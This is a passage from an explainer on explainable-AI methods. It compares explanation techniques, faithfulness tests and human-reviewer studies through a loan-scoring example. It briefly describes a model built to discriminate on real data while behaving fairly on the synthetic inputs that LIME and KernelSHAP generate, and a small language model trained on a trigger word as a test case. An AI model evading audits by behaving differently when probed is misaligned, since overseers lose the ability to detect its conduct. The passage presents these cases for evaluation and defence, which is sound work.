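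Other disagreements mean that at least one method is inaccurate. *XALIGN* (2026) lists places where this is likely, such as where features interact or data is scarce, and treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement is a reasonable way to decide which cases to examine first, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on made-up inputs and can be wrong together. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree, which would reduce conflicts, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

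### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. A post hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, the organisation could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

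An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs using features the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

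She also compares COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs, with a model of three rules based on age, sex and past offences. The two were about equally accurate on data from one Florida county. COMPAS has so many inputs that a typing error rate of 1% would leave a mistake in more than half of its forms. A judge can check the three rules for mistakes and can also see that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime.

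The argument about imperfect copies is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. An explanation of one decision can be exactly right without imitating the whole model. For example, "With debts of 7 you would have been approved" is either true or false of the lender's system, however complex the system is. But even an interpretable model leaves some choices about how to explain its decisions. The loan formula is as readable as a model can be, and there were still three different main reasons for one refusal, all derived from it.

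Trade secrets are one obstacle, because a company that charges for each prediction would have trouble selling a model made of three short rules. Rudin accepts this and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then publish. She responds to the worry that applicants would game a published model by arguing that improving a credit score ought to mean becoming a better borrower. Her answer works for our applicant's debts, since paying them off makes her safer to lend to, but it works less well for a feature that is correlated with repayment without causing it.

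### The accuracy gap

The other common reply is that interpretable models make worse predictions. Rudin calls this a myth for data with meaningful features, such as income and debt. In credit, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid, so 50 points is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

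Interpretable models have improved since then. A popular one is the explainable boosting machine, which gives each feature its own table of points, adds tables for some pairs of features, and sums the entries that apply to a person. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested it on 24 real datasets against two leading gradient boosting programs. It averaged 90.8 points of AUC, compared with 90.9 and 90.8 for the gradient boosting programs. Compact rule models scored about a point lower. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the explainable boosting machine scored 84.3, and the strongest alternatives scored 84.3 to 84.4.

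The gap is larger in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, which reports 91.7 for a complex model and 90.0 for a simpler additive one. The researchers built a predictor from the complex model's explanations alone and found that it lost little accuracy. They conclude that a complex model with explanations can be a good combination. Their test shows that the explanations contain most of the information needed for prediction, but not that any one applicant's reasons are right.

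The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are large networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. The lender then supplies its past loans along with a new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults and found that the latest of these models did best on average. Their advantage was largest where there were few past loans or very few defaults, as is the case for many small lenders.

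They also lead TabArena, a benchmark with 51 datasets from finance, health care and other fields. TabArena uses Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that one method beats the other (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) lists ratings of 1,859 for the foundation model TabPFN-3.5, 1,411 for the gradient boosting program LightGBM, 1,254 for the explainable boosting machine and 988 for linear models. On the usual Elo scale, the explainable boosting machine would lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to TabPFN-3.5 on about 97%.

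A model can win on this benchmark by a tiny margin, so the ratings overstate how much a lender would gain. Even a clear gain in AUC may be worth little. Pratama and Tseng built an elaborate credit model that beat their best single model by 1.4 points. Of 1,422 defaults, it caught only six more than a well-tuned random forest, and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%.

So Rudin is right that accuracy is a poor reason for a lender to choose gradient boosting over an explainable boosting machine. The argument is weaker against the newest foundation models, and lenders with little data probably do lose accuracy by using an interpretable model instead. This situation suits Rudin's modest proposal that anyone who introduces a complex model should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The lender would need to try several, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*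 (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best for classification tasks, such as yes-or-no predictions.

Readable models can also be hard to review in full. Krishnamoorthy's explainable boosting machines averaged 2,278 table entries on the real datasets, about 17 times as many components as the compact rule models. An applicant's score uses only one entry from each table, so it is easy to explain why she was refused, but reviewing the whole model takes a risk officer much longer.

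### Matching the method to the question

The table pairs each method with a question it suits and the person most likely to ask it.

| Who asks | Question | Suitable method | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have got me the loan? | Counterfactual explanation | How she compares with others; there are many valid answers |
| Applicant or reviewer | Why is this score lower than other people's? | Shapley values with a stated baseline | The pass mark; a different baseline can change the main reason |
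| Reviewer | Which facts were enough to settle this? | Anchor | How close the case was; other features that could have changed the result |
| Engineer | How does the model respond to small changes here? | LIME, or gradients if the weights are available | Consistency between runs (LIME); anything about large changes |
| Clinician | Where in the scan was the evidence? | Saliency map | What the model made of that area |
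| Risk officer or regulator | How does the model treat everyone? | Interpretable model | Sometimes accuracy, and often secrecy |

An engineer may need several of these methods in turn. If the engineer suspects that a loan was counted twice, Shapley values would show whether debt had an unusually large effect, and rerunning the application with the corrected debts would show whether the error changed the decision.

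The lender should also store the baseline, the software settings and the random seed (the number that makes a random sample repeatable) with every explanation. If the applicant complains a year later that the reason given in her letter was her job and not her income, the lender will need these records to show where that reason came from.

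## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Engineers have several indirect ways to test whether an explanation matches a complex model, and they usually start with the one that takes the least effort. The tests don't require human subjects, but any of them can give misleading results.

### Randomising the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, like the 1, −2 and 4 in the loan formula. The engineer explains a decision, replaces the weights with random numbers, explains the decision again and compares the two explanations. If they are nearly the same, the explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned.

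Suppose the random weights for the loan formula are 2 for income, 1 for debt and −1 for years in the job. Our applicant's attributions, measured against the average applicant, change from −10, −4 and −20 to −20, +2 and +5, so Shapley values pass the test. A tool that only listed her most unusual features would fail because it would produce the same list both times.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised each network one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and near zero if the rankings are unrelated, and SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in structure. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient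 map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps did not change even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

The second test used a new model, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised the wrong answers. If a map of a CT scan stays the same after the diagnoses have been shuffled, it doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Guided backpropagation also did poorly on this test, because its maps of handwritten digits still highlighted most of the digit.

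Later work made these results look less clear-cut. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its plus and minus signs were scrambled. The method failed only when the comparison ignored signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

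Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem, which is that random noise gets an almost perfect score. The SSIM of two maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance (how far the maps rise and fall together), σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which the test counts as a complete change. Noisy methods therefore have an advantage. Random weights may add to it, because *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that they make gradients noisier.

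Randomising only the top layers also leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and observed the output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods that had done better on the randomisation test.

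Researchers still use the randomisation test, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, classes it as a test of faithfulness. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), correlations between the original and new maps fell to 0.30 or lower after the first layer was randomised, but randomising the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The explanation method could be at fault, or the fourth layer may have little effect on the output. Engineers should therefore record how much both the map and the output change.

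*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods and their tests, calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Its table of published results includes none for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, the tools a lender is most likely to use.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. A good ranking should change the output quickly. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. Evaluators summarise either curve by its area:

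area = (1/d) × Σ c(i), for i from 1 to d

where d is the number of features and c(i) is the output after i steps. For images, a low area is good for deletion and a high area is good for insertion. The usual practice, which Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow, is to replace deleted pixels with zero and to start insertion from a blurred copy.

Our applicant's score was too low, so changing the factors in the order given by a good ranking should raise it quickly. One explanation compared her with the average applicant and ranked years in the job first, then income, then debt. The other compared her with approved applicants of her own age and ranked income first, then years in the job, then debt. The table shows how many points of the gap each ranking closes, and the area is the average share of the gap closed over the three steps.

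| Replacement values | Ranking tested | One feature | Two features | All three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | Years, income, debt | 20 of 34 | 30 of 34 | 34 of 34 | 82% |
| Average applicant | Income, years, debt | 10 of 34 | 30 of 34 | 34 of 34 | 73% |
| Approved applicants of her age | Years, income, debt | 4 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 70% |
| Approved applicants of her age | Income, years, debt | 15 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 87% |

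Each ranking scores higher than the other when the test uses the baseline that ranking was computed from. Since both explanations are correct, the test shows only which one shares its baseline, not which is more faithful. A lender that used the average applicant as the baseline for both the explanation and the test would get a good result almost automatically.

The result also depends on how many features are replaced. The two rankings tie after two features, so an evaluator who stopped there would see no difference between them. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) warns that the choice of threshold can decide a comparison regardless of how good the explanations are.

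Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that the best method under the deletion test changes with the baseline, even for linear models. In the loan formula, replacing a feature with zero changes the score by the weight times the value, which is 30 points for income, 24 for debt and 4 for years. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the score in proportion to the weight alone, so years has the largest effect and income the smallest. Methods that multiply the weight by the value, such as Integrated Gradients, therefore do better when the baseline is zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad do better when it is noise.

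They found the same dependence in a large image network, where the deletion rankings of more than 15 methods changed with the baseline. Insertion rankings were steadier across 11 baselines, but because of a flaw in the test. A method gets 80% of its insertion score while the image is still unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so the test favors whichever method most quickly restores something resembling a normal photograph. None of the existing baselines they tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

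Developers can also build a tool to do well on the test. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce rankings that directly maximise the insertion area. Although the network also did well on several other tests, including weight randomisation, a high insertion score for it mostly shows that the training worked.

Deletion and insertion check only the order of the features. Infidelity, a related measure, checks the numbers:

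infidelity = average of [ I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here f is the model, x is the applicant, I is a random change to her features, and φ is the explanation. I·φ multiplies each change by its attribution and sums the results to give the drop in score that the explanation predicts. If our applicant's income falls by 1 thousand euros, her score falls by 1 point. LIME's weight of 1 predicts this with zero error. Her Shapley value of −10 gives an error of (−10 − 1)² = 121, because it is a total and not a rate. Dividing it by the difference between her income and the average, which is also −10, gives 1 point per thousand euros and reduces the error to zero. An engineer who skipped this conversion would wrongly conclude that the Shapley values were unfaithful.

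All these tests feed the model artificial inputs, and a dishonest company could exploit that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which a model discriminates when given real people's data but not when given the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so their explanations show no discrimination. A deletion test that relied on similar inputs could also miss the discrimination.

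### Retraining without the top features

When a model's accuracy falls after features are removed, the cause may be the unfamiliar blanks and not the lost information. Remove And Retrain, or ROAR, deals with this by training a new model on data that already contains the blanks. The engineer removes the top-ranked features from every case, trains the new model and measures its accuracy on test data. The engineer then does the same with randomly chosen features and compares:

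ROAR gap = accuracy without random features − accuracy without top-ranked features

A large gap shows that the features the explanation picked out held information about the outcome that the remaining data lacked. In the reverse test, Keep And Retrain, the engineer keeps only the top-ranked features and checks whether a new model can learn from them.

The drawback is that both versions test a new model rather than the one that made the decision. Suppose the lender had a complex model that relied on years in the job, and the training data also included age. A new model trained without years in the job could recover much of the same information from age. Its accuracy would barely fall, so a correct explanation of the original model would look poor. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but differ in their attributions, so there is little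 reason to assume the new model works like the original.

Blanks can also reveal information. If the explanation ranks years of service first only for people with short service, the lender will blank out that value only for them. The new model can then learn that a blank means short service.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But every point on the curve requires training another model, so researchers have mostly used ROAR on a small scale.

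### Stability under small changes

If two applicants are nearly identical and get nearly the same score, they should get similar explanations. Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in the explanation within a small distance r of the applicant:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Raising the applicant's income from 30 to 30.5 changes the attribution for income from −10 to −9.5, which is not a concern. If the attribution had changed to +10, the reviewer could hardly rely on either number.

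A low score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A lender that told every applicant "your debts are too high" would have perfectly stable explanations. An explanation with a high score may also be faithful. In the version of the formula with a 6-point penalty for people who earn less than 35 and have less than two years in the job, someone with one year in the job and an income of 34.9 has an attribution of −8.1 for income, compared with −5 at an income of 35. The explanation changes abruptly because the model's output does, and smoothing it would hide the penalty.

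Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that instability is a structural result of approximating a complex model with a simpler one, so better methods cannot fix it. This is a position paper without experiments, and the available measurements suggest that instability depends heavily on the method. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained networks on a task designed to make gradients jump. On those networks, max-sensitivity averaged 97 for gradients multiplied by the input, 55 for one version of LIME and about 1 for Shapley value sampling, which averages over random orders of the features.

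The score also depends on the model. The same gradient method scored only 1.9 on a network the researchers had built by hand for the task. This supports the argument in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) that a stability result for one method on one model shouldn't be generalised to others.

### Models with a known right answer

The most direct test is to explain a model whose workings are known. Lee and colleagues built small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and measured the squared difference between each method's attributions and the correct ones. On a plain weighted sum like the loan formula, all seven methods they tested had zero or near-zero error.

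The methods performed differently on harder models. One network depended on features whose value was zero, much as a heart rate of zero would be important in a medical model. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives such features an attribution of zero, so this method had an average error of 11.9, while all the others had errors at or near zero. When some features cancelled others, the error was 0.06 for Shapley value sampling and 0.47 for KernelSHAP.

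That last difference is odd, because both programs estimate Shapley values. Lee and colleagues link KernelSHAP's weak results to its use of a linear approximation. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values if it covers every combination of features. Sampling too few combinations is therefore a likely cause, which a lender could check by sampling more.

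The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions back through a network, should have given no credit to features that didn't affect the prediction. Instead, it had an average error of 62.9 because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Moving the step reduced the error to zero. A company that used the library without testing it could have given out wrong reasons without noticing.

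Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. Removing parts of the text one at a time identified the trigger with a perfect score of 1.00. Shapley value sampling scored 0.67, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On a second model, which followed the trigger less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

Even a known right answer can depend on the choice of baseline. Most of the answers in the XAI-Units benchmark come from setting features to zero, so by that standard an explanation that compares our applicant with the average applicant would count as wrong.

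Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid an external baseline for tables. They lower one feature by a small step and record the effect:

g(j) = f(x) − f(x with feature j one step lower)

This measures how the model responds to a small change, so it suits LIME's slopes better than totals such as Shapley values. The image tests use silhouettes of artificial birds made of removable parts. The original dataset included birds with missing parts in the training images, so that a bird with its wings removed would still resemble images used in training.

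An explanation is correct in this test if it identifies what the model uses, even if the model has learned the wrong thing. The test therefore still works on a poor model, such as the study's time-series classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.63 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). The study tested nine methods across tables, images and time series and found significant limitations.

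Stefanowski describes earlier experiments of this kind in which explanations matched a model's predictions well but still missed some features or gave others the wrong importance. Success on a small artificial model is limited evidence, because a method that handles ten clean features may fail on a bank's real model.

### Benchmarks and conflicting scores

No explanation method has performed best overall in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites the LATEC benchmark of 2024, which tested 17 methods with 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics. With so many metrics, a developer can usually find one that gives their preferred method a good score.

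Failures on simple cases are more useful than rankings. If a method can't find the right answer on a hand-built model with a penalty like the one above, the lender has good reason not to use it on a more complicated model. When comparing methods, the lender should use the same baseline for all of them and publish that baseline with the results. Even then, the scores don't predict whether an explanation will help a reviewer.

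### When the data change

An explanation that passes every test may be out of date a few months later if the process that generates the data changes. Researchers call this change concept drift. Stefanowski points out that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data, and that most evaluation measures apply to only a single point in time.

The lender's explanations could become outdated in two ways. First, the comparison group might change. If the average applicant's income rose from 40 to 44, the attribution for our applicant's income would change from −10 to −14, even though her file and the formula had stayed the same.

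Second, the lender might update the model, which can make a true explanation false. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that debts of 7 would have got her the loan, then reduces the points for each year in the job from 4 to 2. If she pays her debts down to 7 straight away and reapplies, she will score 40 + 30 − 14 + 2 = 58, and the lender will refuse her because the pass mark is 60.

These tests would also not detect that a model had become less accurate because conditions changed. If unemployment rose and long service stopped predicting repayment, the old formula would make worse decisions, but an explanation of it would be as faithful as before.

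The simplest way to monitor explanations is to recompute them at intervals. Stefanowski and colleagues have tried to measure the changes more precisely. In one project, they chose prototypes (typical cases) before and after a change and measured how far these had moved. In another, they grouped similar cases, found a shared counterfactual for each group, and compared the old and new counterfactuals by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction. On its own, the second measure would not detect our applicant's problem, because "reduce your debts by 5" and "reduce your debts by 6" point in the same direction even though only one of them now gets her the loan.

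The lender could catch this by keeping a fixed set of past applications and explaining them again after every update. If it also kept the baseline fixed, any change in the explanations beyond sampling error would have to come from the model.

### Legal experts and the European Court of Human Rights

A faithful explanation may still make no sense to an expert. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The model had an F1 score of 0.77. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract rationales, passages presented as the reasons for a prediction.

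They measured faithfulness in two ways:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the rationale))

where p is the model's confidence in its original prediction. Sufficiency is high if the rationale alone keeps the model confident, and comprehensiveness is high if removing it makes the model less so. After adjusting both scores for what an empty text would get, MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78. Randomly chosen passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so it was only clearly better than chance on comprehensiveness.

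A legal expert then read the rationales for ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that outcome and were sufficient to reach it. ISR's rationales failed on both counts in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were broken fragments, such as "stated that, based". A second expert had picked whole paragraphs, or long continuous parts of them, from the same cases. These passages were far more often sufficient, although they contained less text in total than MaRC's.

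The model may actually respond to these fragments. If so, the rationales are faithful, and the expert's objection is a reason to distrust the model. A lender that rejected every explanation its bankers found strange would reject true ones too, including the explanation that the man got his loan because of his fifteen years in the job.

The other possibility is that the faithfulness scores are too generous. MaRC searches for passages that are sufficient and comprehensive, which gives it an advantage on tests that measure those two properties. When Namazov and colleagues used ROAR instead, ISR did better than MaRC, though neither did best. Some of the broken text may also come from the settings, which required ISR to choose short strings of words. The study had one expert judge ten cases, which is enough to show that faithfulness scores and expert opinion can disagree, but not how often they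 do.

The researchers also tried to replace the expert with language models. On whether the rationales were sufficient, the best of three open models scored 0.40 for agreement with the expert, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. All three models are now old, so newer ones might do better.

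## Testing whether explanations help the people who review AI advice

An explanation can be completely faithful and still not change a lender's decisions. The reviewer may skip it, or read it and accept the same scores as before. To find out whether it helps, the lender has to compare the decisions reviewers make with and without it.

Researchers seldom run this comparison. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%) included any evaluation with people. The share depends on which papers are counted. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which one paper in five included a user evaluation.

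Many existing tests are weak. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers with user studies. They report that most fell short on basics such as comparing the explanation with an alternative or a placebo, discussing limitations, or giving enough detail for others to repeat the work. The participants and tasks also bore little resemblance to real users and real work. Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies and found that researchers often did not evaluate the explanation itself. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 52 publications on saliency maps. In about half of them, the user study was an add-on to a new technical method, so the people testing the explanation had often just built it.

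### Designing a sound study

Suppose the lender wants to know whether a chart of Shapley values helps its reviewers catch wrong scores. It should test the chart on its own reviewers, with real applications and the usual few minutes for each file. It also needs cases where it knows the right answer. These are hard to find because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but the lender can create them by planting errors in past applications, such as a loan that the software counts twice.

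Volunteers would be easier to recruit than a lender's own staff, but their results may not apply to the staff. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a project on matching academic papers to peer reviewers. The researchers first tested substitute participants on a substitute task, and found that explanations made the participants more confident. A lender that ran only this kind of test wouldn't know whether explanations help its own staff make better decisions.

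Some reviewers should see the score with no explanation. Without this group, the lender might credit the chart with an improvement that came from the score. To learn whether the AI system is useful at all, the lender also needs a group that sees neither the score nor the chart.

Another group should get a placebo explanation, which looks like the real one but contains no information about the case. The lender could use a chart with the right labels and bars of random length. People may trust a score more just because a reason comes with it, or they may read the file more slowly because there is more on the screen. If the placebo works as well as the real chart, the lender could do without the explanation software and ask reviewers to take more time.

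The planted errors matter because most scores are right. A reviewer who accepts all of them will look competent, even though she is showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Suppose 10 of 100 scores are wrong:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores caught | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct scores left alone | 88 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
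| Right decisions in total | 91 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

With the explanation, reviewers caught twice as many errors but also overruled more correct scores, so total accuracy stayed the same. Reporting only the total would make it look as if the explanation had no effect. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the lender and the applicant.

The lender should record reviewers' confidence separately from their accuracy, so that it doesn't mistake reassurance for better decisions. It helps to compare a reviewer's confidence when she is right with her confidence when she is wrong. A good explanation should widen that difference, while one that raises her confidence equally in both cases only makes her harder to correct.

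Finally, the study has to be large enough. With 20 reviewers per group and ten planted errors per reviewer, each group has 200 chances to catch an error. If reviewers catch around 30%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 9 percentage points, and wider once the lender accounts for some reviewers being more careful than others. A study of this size would probably not detect the effect of a chart that helped reviewers catch five more errors in every hundred.

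### Changes with practice

Some experiments switch the AI's help on and off for the same person from case to case, which saves money because they need fewer participants. But what a reviewer learns on the cases with help affects how she handles the ones without it. For example, if she sees a run of sensible explanations and comes to trust the scores, she may check less carefully even when no explanation appears. Her reviews then get worse on both kinds of case, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the harm.

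Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use a system repeatedly. Wang and Baiocchi split the overall effect into two parts:

overall effect = first-use effect + habituation effect

The first-use effect is the change in a person's performance when they first get help. The habituation effect is the difference in performance between someone who has had the help all along and someone who has just received it. Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 30% of errors without explanations, 45% when they first receive them, and 33% after using them for a month. The first-use effect is +15 percentage points, the habituation effect is −12, and the overall effect is +3. A one-day experiment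 would have measured only the first-use effect.

They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it. If reviewers who lose their explanations after a month catch 24% of errors, and reviewers who never had explanations catch 30%, the effect is −6 points. The lender then has reason to worry that the first group has got out of the habit of checking.

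Wang and Baiocchi would measure all of these by giving some people help throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times. They developed the design for AI advice in general, but a lender could use it to test explanations by showing everyone the score and varying only the chart. Estimates from this design can be less precise, so a small lender may not have enough reviewers to use it.

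### The Feedzai study

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, ran one of the most detailed recent tests. They compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in the baseline. The 37 participants reviewed a total of 3,735 cases from five datasets, which covered card payments, two kinds of credit, incomes and maternal health. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew machine learning or Shapley values well.

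For each case, participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the underlying data. They decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. Each participant worked under several conditions, including one without an explanation. All eight versions used the same layout.

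The results are odds ratios. The odds of a right decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio of 1 means the explanation made no difference. The table's baseline is no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average explanation for clarity. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
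| Zero | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Average values | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |
| Uniform (random values within a range) | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Joint-marginal (each feature drawn separately) | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
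| Counterfactual (altered cases) | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 |
| Real cases filtered by outcome | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

No version reliably changed accuracy, but the margins of error are wide. If people get 80% of cases right without an explanation, the best estimate for the joint-marginal version is 83%, with a 95% range of roughly 77% to 87%. That range includes both a loss of three points and a gain of seven, and a seven-point gain would be well worth having for a company that reviews thousands of payments.

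The effect on confidence is clearer. An odds ratio of 1.58 means that if participants would have called their confidence strong in half of the cases, they would now do so in about 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write in their summary that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Three versions raised the odds of strong confidence by about half or more, while the uniform version barely changed them.

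That variation is useful because the study does not seem to have included a placebo. If people had become more confident just from seeing a chart, all eight versions should have had about the same effect. The content of certain charts must have been more persuasive, even though it didn't lead to measurably better decisions.

Tests without people did not predict which charts participants would like. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test and got the worst clarity rating. Participants also found the charts based on filtered cases confusing, although these had the most concentrated attributions, which researchers often assume are easier to understand. However, every chart had four bars, so this result doesn't show that people dislike short explanations.

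Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call the rise in confidence a severe risk of automation bias. It is a warning sign, but to demonstrate the bias, the published table would need to show how often people with and without explanations accepted wrong scores, and it doesn't. Participants did much worse on cases where the model's score was further from the truth (an odds ratio of 0.19). They may have accepted the model's mistakes, or those cases may have been hard for everyone.

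The researchers work for a fraud-detection company that could have an interest in the results, although it gains little from reporting that explanations failed to help analysts. The researchers have also released the case reviews, so outsiders can check the analysis. AIhub reports that in an earlier test, LIME, Shapley values and Tree Interpreter also did not improve fraud analysts' decisions. That test used real analysts, who had to take time away from their normal work to participate.

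### Nurses, doctors and teachers

Hospital staff may have to justify a decision to colleagues and patients, so they could have more use for reasons than a fraud analyst does. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested software that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses each judged six suggestions with a brief explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

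Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence was 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without, on a seven-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant, although most participants who engaged with the explanations said they found them useful.

Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with explanations, the median share of viewing time participants spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations partly replaced checking the plan. This would be a problem because the plan is where a manager would see that a suggestion leaves the night shift without an experienced nurse.

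The shift in attention away from the plan may be harmless. Extra text takes time to read, so some shift was inevitable, and a manager who knows what a suggestion is for may need less time to check it. The experiment can't show whether this is so, because the researchers measured whether people accepted suggestions, not whether they were right to. If they had planted bad suggestions, they could have seen whether the people who looked less at the plan also missed more errors.

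The same study shows that lower confidence isn't always a sign of careful thought. Another part of the software forecast how much care patients would need, and one version added a shaded band to show how uncertain the forecast was. Confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94, partly because the band confused participants. Many took the day with the highest peak to be the most uncertain, when they should have looked for where the band was widest.

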